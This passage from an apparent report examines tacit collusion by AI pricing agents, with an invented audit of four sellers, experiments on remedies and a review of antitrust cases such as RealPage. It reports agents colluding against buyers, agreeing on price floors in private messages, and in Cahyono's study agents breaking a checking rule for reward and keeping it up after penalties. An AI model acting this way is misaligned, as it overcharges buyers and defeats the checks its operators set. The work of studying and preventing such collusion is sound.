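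- The size of the cut matters. Against the pair that matched cuts, a cut of up to 5% paid and a cut of 20% did not.

The operator should therefore try price cuts of several sizes, and also replace one agent with a program that keeps undercutting the others. It should check the test itself by telling some agents to punish price cuts and confirming that the test detects the punishment.

### Repeat the runs

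The number of independent runs matters more than the number of rounds, since rounds within a run depend on one another. Lee and Park ran three Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers three times with the same instructions, for 300 rounds each time. The average index was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The 95% range for the true average is about −1.3 to 2.1, which includes both a ruinous price war and a perfect cartel.

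For agents that learn, the operator has to repeat the training too. In Tran and Yu's study, four of nine pairs punished, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 14% to 79%. It also helps to fix the number of runs and the main comparisons in advance, because someone who tries many groups and reports the most striking one will find patterns due to chance.

### An invented audit of four sellers

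All the results in this example are invented. A marketplace wants to know whether four sellers can safely use the same language-model agent to set prices. The auditor simulates the earlier 100-buyer market, in which everyone buys from the cheapest seller, with prices in steps of 0.10.

The outsiders are the buyers, who lose 100 × (price paid − 10) per round. The auditor uses the lowest price on offer as the price paid, because an average of all four would include prices that nobody pays.

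When sellers raise the price from the competitive level of 10 to the joint price of 20, each seller's earnings rise from 0 to 250 and buyers lose 1,000. Four sellers can hold that price only if their discount factor, the value they place on the next round relative to the current one, is at least 0.75. The agents are instructed to use 0.95, so a coalition could last.

The auditor first runs one agent against three programs that always charge 16. It charges 15.90 in 19 of 20 runs, so it can undercut. The auditor then runs each of the following groups 20 times for 300 rounds and averages the last 100 rounds.

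| Group | Average price paid | Buyers' loss per round | 95% range of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 17.00 | 700 | 630 to 770 |
| Four agents, no messages | 14.00 | 400 | 330 to 470 |
| Four agents, private channel | 18.00 | 800 | 680 to 920 |
| Four agents told that only the current round counts, no messages | 10.60 | 60 | 20 to 100 |
| Two agents from each of two models, no messages | 13.10 | 310 | 190 to 430 |

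Without messages, the four agents' profit-gain index is 0.4. Prices fall almost to cost when the agents stop valuing the future, which suggests that they keep prices high because of the later consequences of cutting them. Mixing models reduces the loss by 90, but the 95% range runs from about −45 to 225, so the auditor can't conclude that mixing helps. In two of the runs with a private channel, the agents agreed on a minimum price of 18 and then undercut one another to about 11. Someone who read only the messages would have counted those runs as successful cartels.

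Next, the auditor copies the four-agent market without messages and forces one seller to charge 13.90 for a single round. This is what happens in a typical run:

| Round | Price of the seller that cut | Price of each rival | Profit of the seller that cut | Its profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.90 | 14.00 | 390 | 100 |
| 2 | 13.90 | 11.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 to 5 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 25 | 100 |
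| 6 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 onwards | 14.00 | 14.00 | 100 | 100 |

The seller gains 290 at once from the price cut but loses 345 in later rounds, using a discount factor of 0.95, for a net loss of 55. Rivals competing only for the next round's customers would have charged 13.80, but these cut their prices to 11 and then raise them again. The cut loses money in 17 of 20 runs. The auditor also replaces one agent with a program that always undercuts the cheapest rival. The program earns about 60 a round over the next 50 rounds, compared with 100 for an agent that keeps its price up.

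The auditor concludes that the four agents collude tacitly and that this costs buyers about 400 a round. A private channel would double the loss, but even without one the agents would not be safe to use with these instructions. A cleverer plan for undercutting might still break up the coalition. The verdict applies only to this model, these instructions and this market, so the marketplace would need a new audit if any of them changed.

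## Changing rewards, information and law so that a coalition does not pay

In the invented audit, four pricing agents cost a marketplace's buyers about 400 a round. The marketplace could refuse to host the agents, or it could change what they earn, what they can see or what the buyers can do. Idowu and colleagues sort the measures used against human cartels into five groups (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance) and propose a version of each for AI agents. Most of the proposals have little experimental evidence, so it helps to ask which payoff each would change.

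### Paying the first agent to break ranks

A leniency programme spares the first cartel member to confess, as the European Commission spared MAN. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could do the same for agents. The first agent to stop colluding and hand over its logs would escape the penalty, and agents that reported later would get less leniency.

The reward for defecting from a coalition can be small. In the audit, a seller that cut its price for one round gained 290 and then lost 345, so a bounty of 60 would have more than covered its net loss of 55. Buyers would have saved about 1,500 during the price war that followed. But the sellers could also stage a price cut to collect the bounty. If the others ignored a one-round cut to 13.90, buyers would save only 10 and the seller would still receive its 60. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting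 to collect such rewards.

Banerjee proposed a rule in 2023 that is meant to cost the platform nothing. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Since cutting is now safe, every seller wants to go first, prices fall at once, and the platform never pays. This works only on agents that look ahead. A Q-learning program responds to rewards it has received, so the platform would probably have to pay out many times before the program learned to cut its price.

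A platform could instead run separate agents whose only reward comes from reporting collusion. Reports from competitors are less reliable. In the vending-machine games, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol demanded a fine for a rival that had only matched its price. An agent that learned high prices by trial and error may also not recognize that it is colluding, and so have nothing to confess. Bounties could harm a team that is supposed to cooperate by giving its agents a reason to watch one another instead of working.

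### Sending buyers to the seller that cuts

Marketplaces decide which offers shoppers see first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give extra exposure to sellers that cut their prices. In theory, such rules can help buyers even when the sellers are extremely patient. In simulations with Q-learning programs, the platform sometimes also had to favour particular sellers based on their past prices.

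The audit's market shows why past prices matter. Suppose the platform sends all 100 buyers to the first seller to price below 14 and keeps them there for *k* rounds, whatever the others charge. That seller gains by cutting its price if the discount factor raised to the power *k* is below 0.75, even if the other sellers never cooperate with it again. With a discount factor of 0.95, six rounds are enough.

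The drawback is that the platform may hide cheaper offers from buyers during those six rounds. Buyers benefit only if the threat of being shut out keeps sellers' prices low from the start.

### Fines and damages

A fine lowers the joint gain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterring collusion, which in the notation used earlier is

*p* × *S* ≥ *C* − *N*

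Here *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the agent's loss from that penalty. Each seller in the audit gains 100 a round from the coalition. If a monitor catches colluders in 5% of rounds, the penalty has to take at least 2,000 from each of them.

Charging sellers for the buyers' loss removes the reason to collude only if the charge takes the whole gain from colluding. If the marketplace takes half of every overcharge, it halves the rewards for both colluding and undercutting, so the sellers need no more patience than before to keep colluding.

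Fines are also hard to assign because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, investigators may be unable to tell which agent or which part of its training produced the high price. A penalised agent can return under a new identity, but fining the company that runs it avoids this problem. If fines punish every kind of coordination, agents may stop cooperating in ways that help everyone.

### A warning, a penalty and a new seller

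In September 2026, Garra compared three remedies in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Pairs of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 played Calvano's price game for 300 rounds, with one of two instructions from the experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. The cautious instruction was to do nothing that would undermine profitability. The bolder one mentioned aggressive pricing and included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

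The remedies were as follows:

- A warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market.
- A deduction from profit, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges. The chance of detection rose with the average price. The agents saw only their reduced profit, not the formula.
- A third seller that drew its prices at random from around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

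Garra's index resembles the profit-gain index but is based on prices.

| Remedy | Average price, cautious instruction | Index, cautious instruction | Index, bolder instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deduction from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the cautious instruction and no remedy, all seven runs ended above the competitive price. Six did so with the warning, three with the deduction and none with the third seller. Seven runs are too few to rank the warning and the deduction with confidence, and the results cover only one model.

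The deduction follows a 2005 model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' notes that they had noticed a regulator. They apparently changed their prices in response to lower profit without knowing why it had fallen, which suggests that a penalty can work on agents that do not understand it. But whoever sets the penalty needs accurate figures for the sellers' costs.

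The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers, as any competitor would. The competitive price for the two agents fell to about 1.38, and they charged even less. Similarly, according to Idowu and colleagues, three French mobile operators avoided selling cheap plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. However, a marketplace that starts selling competes with the sellers it serves and may drive some of them out.

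Changing the instruction did more to lower prices than either the warning or the deduction. Agents with the bolder instruction priced below the competitive level even with no remedy. The instruction would cost nothing to adopt, but a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to do so unless a marketplace or regulator requires it.

### Published rules that carry penalties

A written ban may do very little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the game in which Lin's two firms had divided two markets. They ran it 90 times each with no rules, with a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and with published rules that a separate program enforced.

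That program looked at each firm's output, prices and market shares. If it found evidence that the firms had divided the market, it could move a firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. A firm could return to good standing by behaving competitively. The program could take only the steps listed in the published rules, and it logged each one it took. Every round, the agents received a notice of their status and the penalties they faced.

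The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The average grade fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with enforced rules, and the share of severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6%. The ban alone made no reliable difference. Because the agents received notices as well as penalties, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

Another weakness of the grades is that they depend on how far each firm specialises in one good and how far one firm dominates each market, compared with what would happen under competition. If both firms cut their output of both goods by the same proportion, prices would rise but the grade would be 0. Agents that learned to avoid the penalty this way would appear to have stopped colluding while buyers kept overpaying. Measuring what buyers pay would fix this.

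### Coalitions that outlast their reward

These experiments applied the remedies from the start, but an operator may have to break up a coalition that has already formed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows that this can be harder than preventing one.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs were far too long to send through the message channel, so an agent that followed the rules always had to reject, but the reward favoured accepting. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono saved their memories and restarted them from that point with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents then accepted against the rules.

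| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so it cancelled the gain from accepting sound work but probably did not make accepting worse than rejecting. A larger penalty might have worked better.

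Replacing one of the two agents did not stop the rule-breaking either. While the reward continued, the remaining agent and the newcomer were both breaking the rule within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Newcomers from a different model also broke the rule in 69 of 90 runs. Unlike Q-learning programs, which learn to suit one partner, Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary was good enough, a lesson they could apply with any partner.

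Wiping both memories ended the behaviour when the reward had also stopped. If the reward continued, fresh DeepSeek pairs resumed it in every run. An operator should therefore change the reward before clearing the memories. Clearing them also erases any useful experience they held.

Fixing the rule worked best. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted 135 pieces of faulty work, they accepted only 2. This suggests that they had been working around an impossible requirement and were still willing to catch bad work. The experiment is good evidence that habits persist in an agent's memory, but a coalition that earns money from buyers might be harder to stop.

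### Hiding prices and closing channels

Sealed bids make it harder for a cartel to deter price cuts, because a member can undercut the others and win the contract before they can react. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made the companies stop announcing non-binding future price increases. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying or averaging information about rivals, changing pseudonyms, and giving each agent a separate view of the market.

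Patient agents can keep colluding even if they miss many price cuts or learn of them late. By the stability condition, the four sellers in the audit could keep colluding unless they missed about 84% of each other's price cuts. Delaying price information by six rounds would also be enough to stop them in principle, but a seller that loses all its customers to a cheaper rival knows at once that something has happened. Shoppers need to see prices, so a marketplace can hide them from sellers only by limiting how sellers' software collects them.

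Closing message channels removes the quickest way to reach an agreement, although Anthropic's agents kept matching prices through a public board. Closing the channels also stops useful messages, such as those the teams with private numbers depended on. A company could allow messages between agents that share a task and block them between agents that check or compete with each other.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. But mixing language models from different companies has not reliably lowered prices, so a marketplace should test such a mix before relying on it.

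### Giving the outsider a move

Buyers can defend themselves better if one agent shops for many of them and can postpone orders. Snyder's formula implies that sellers can never hold the full monopoly price if the buyer loses no more by waiting a round than the sellers do, though they can still charge more than the competitive price. But language-model shopping agents have biases, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit them. Buyers who pool their orders also form a coalition, which can harm small suppliers.

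A company whose agents work together has stronger options, because it can refuse their work. Suppose the writer and the checker in the earlier example each earn 1 for every piece of code that the checker approves. If the company inspects one approved piece in ten, it has to deduct more than 10 from each agent for every faulty piece it finds to make approving faulty code unprofitable. Idowu and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, so that agents cannot predict every check and behave well only then. A person should also be able to suspend the agents at once, but this helps only if the person learns of the problem in time.

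### Why the law seldom reaches tacit collusion

American price-fixing law requires an agreement, and under *Twombly* parallel prices alone are not enough to pursue a case. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* says the main legal gaps when autonomous agents collude arise from the need to prove intent and agreement.

This limit has a practical reason. A court can order competitors to stop talking to each other, but it would be hard to order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road, and competitive sellers watch each other's prices too.

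### The RealPage cases

The largest test of these rules in the United States concerns RealPage's software, which recommended rents to competing landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used the landlords' confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, and contained "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

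The government argued that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share data and to use software that aligned their prices. It did not allege that they had met and agreed on a rent. In a later filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department added that the landlords understood that the arrangement was likely to align their prices. On this theory, a company can be liable for joining a system that it knows will coordinate prices, even if it never speaks to a competitor.

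RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms change what the software can see and how easily a landlord can depart from a recommendation:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to override a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
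- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) questioned whether these terms go far enough, because RealPage can still recommend rents above the market level. The government itself had alleged that recommendations raise rents even when landlords reject them. If so, landlords' right to override them only partly protects tenants.

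The government settled with Willow Bridge in July 2026, when the court had not yet entered the RealPage judgment. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) forbids Willow Bridge from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", on which pricing software to use. It also bars most outside software that sets minimum rents or rewards the company for accepting recommendations, but exempts products that comply with the RealPage settlement.

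Tenants brought their own cases in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some state cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders but can't recover money for residents covered by the private settlements. In the District of Columbia's case, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

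Settlements avoid a trial, so they leave open how far the government's theory extends. The theory fits a shared supplier with confidential data much better than two sellers whose separate agents read public prices.

### State laws and federal guidelines

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies in every industry to any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the method recommends. Starting a case under the state's antitrust statute is now easier because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

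New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents by following software that collects data from several owners and recommends rents to them. A case can therefore rest on the use of such software, without proof that the landlords talked to each other.

Neither statute clearly covers sellers that independently train their own programs. Sellers that use the same language model to read rivals' prices might have a common pricing method under California's definition, but a plaintiff would still need to show an agreement or coercion.

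The U.S. Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, with algorithmic pricing among the topics, according to the Justice Department. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the new guidelines to require evidence of coordination beyond competitors' use of the same software. Antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked for clarity on outside pricing algorithms that use several rivals' confidential data. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July and appear not to have published a draft by early December.

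Rules against collusion can also prohibit agreements that might protect outsiders. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down development together, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked specialists, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from an agreement not to compete. As with the fishing fleets and the oil producers, the difficulty is that a joint slowdown could make people safer but could also protect the companies from newcomers.

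### Europe

European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors to restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between them. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that if an agency knew of the message and stayed silent, a court could presume it had taken part. Agencies could avoid that presumption by distancing themselves, for instance by objecting to the message or reporting it.

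The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a company can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. They compare the algorithm to an employee who works under the company's direction. As in America, though, a company doesn't break the rules just by adapting to rivals' public prices.

### Who is liable when nobody agreed

An AI agent can't pay damages, so any liability falls on the companies behind it. When competitors use software from the same supplier, the supplier can be liable, and so can the companies that understood what the software would do. When agents agree on a price floor in messages, as Anthropic's did, the European comparison of agents to employees suggests that the companies that deployed them are liable. American courts could reach the same result, but that is less certain when no person knew about the messages.

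If separate agents have only learned to match each other's high prices, probably nobody is liable under American federal or European competition law, and the buyers bear the loss. A marketplace can act without proving an agreement. It can make competitive pricing a condition of selling there, and remove or retrain agents that fail its tests.
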